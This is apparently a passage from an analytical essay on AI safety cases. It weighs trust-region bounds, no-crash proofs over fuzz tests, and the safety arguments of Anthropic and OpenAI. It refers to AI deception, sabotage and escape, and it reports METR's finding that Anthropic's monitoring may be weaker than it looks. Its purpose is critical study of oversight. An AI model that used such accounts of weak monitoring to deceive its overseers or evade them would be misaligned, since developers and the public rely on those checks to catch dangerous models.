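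EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs based on existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude proved for 239 of these test programs that no input under 64 megabytes causes a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The Rocq proof checker confirmed each proof. The guarantee assumes a RISC-V processor, a model of the Linux operating system, a single thread and a fixed memory budget.

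There are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs of that size, so no amount of testing could establish the same result. The trust-region bounds are hard to compute because they depend on an unknown maximum over states. The proofs avoid this problem because the program's code determines what happens in every case. But the property they establish is very narrow. A library can return a wrong answer without crashing, and the proofs don't rule out other bugs. If the software ran a robot's policy, such a proof would show that the program keeps running, but the program could still steer the robot off a ledge.

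A safety case could still use the result directly. An engineer might need to claim that a component will not crash on any input under 64 megabytes, and the premises are specific enough to check. A guarantee that the cost will not exceed 705 adds nothing to a safety case if the cost can't exceed 100 anyway.

### What developers' safety arguments rest on

Developers of the most capable models currently argue for safety mostly from tests, experience and safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks its argument about misalignment into eight claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably mitigate much of the remaining danger. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments and an alignment assessment.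 The safeguards include monitoring, isolated computing environments and reviews of code changes.

The evaluation group METR examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version made the reviewers think the monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

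An argument based on limited capabilities stops holding as models improve. In November, METR reviewed another part of the same report with much more access to internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that catastrophic risks were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

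In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* similarly called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. The initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and investigations of misalignment incidents.

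OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes several layers of protection. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company also tests models for alignment, monitors how staff use them, and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

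Neither the eight claims in Anthropic's misalignment argument nor the protections that OpenAI lists include a trust-region bound, even though both companies train their models partly with reinforcement learning. This is unsurprising, because the bounds are vacuous at the usual settings. Even a tight bound would limit changes in the training reward, while these arguments concern deception, sabotage and escape.

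Such a bound is unlikely to help with one limitation listed in Anthropic's report, the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale, because a new, larger model isn't a small update of an older one. If the two models usually write different responses to the same prompt, the TV between their responses is close to 1, and no bound based on policy change is informative.

### When "guaranteed" misleads

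A weak guarantee can do harm if people take it for a strong one. People easily extend the word "guarantee" from a theorem to an idealized algorithm, then to the code, and finally to the trained system, although fewer of the theorem's conditions hold at each step. The description of CPO as guaranteeing constraint satisfaction, mentioned earlier, is an example.

Titles make this worse because they have no room for conditions. Liu, Zhou and colleagues prove the "zero or bounded constraint violation" in their title only for environments with few enough states to count. The "safe" in "safe policy iteration" refers to updates that won't lower the return, not to preventing injury or damage. Someone who knows only the title of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* could think the guarantee applies to the system in the real world, but the paper defines it relative to a model of the world.

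Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that rubber-stamp a decision. A vacuous theorem suits such a document because it is correct, looks rigorous and can't lead to an inconvenient result. The danger is that a reviewer accepts it in place of a test. Feakins and colleagues also discuss an objection from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. For bounds, it would help if a safety case gave the guaranteed value and the possible range wherever it calls something guaranteed.

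Even an informative bound covers only the reward or cost that someone wrote down. In CPO's Gather tasks, the cost counts the bombs the robot touches. If the robot damaged something else on the way to an apple, that damage would add nothing to the cost, and every bound on the cost would still hold.

Limiting the change in the policy itself offers some protection even against harms that nobody has thought to measure, because the elementary trajectory limit applies to any quantity with a known range. With the program that falls back on the old policy whenever the TV exceeds 0.001, any harm that adds between 0 and 1 per step can rise by at most 9.1 points above its old level. So if long experience has shown the old policy to be harmless, some of that evidence carries over to the new one. But the margin is much too wide for catastrophes, since the probability of any particular event could still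 rise by 9.5 percentage points over 100 steps.

### One layer among several

Defenders of loose guarantees can reply that no single safeguard has to be sufficient. Buhl and colleagues suggest combining independent arguments, each of which may be flawed, and OpenAI's protections follow the same principle. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous updates. If they fail independently, one dangerous update in a thousand gets past all three, but if they all miss the same updates, 10% get through.

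This reply works for a weak safeguard, which still reduces the risk if it catches one dangerous update in ten. It doesn't work for a vacuous bound, which permits every possible outcome and so never rejects an update.

The trust region can be a useful safeguard even when its theorem gives no useful bound, because it limits how much the failure rate can rise between tests. In the earlier example with a KL limit of 0.01 for whole episodes, a failure rate of one in a million could rise to about 1% after two updates. Running 300 test episodes in a simulator after each update would detect a 1% failure rate with 95% probability, so the operator would probably find the problem by the second update. The usual limit of 0.01 per step is too loose, since it lets failures become common in a single update.
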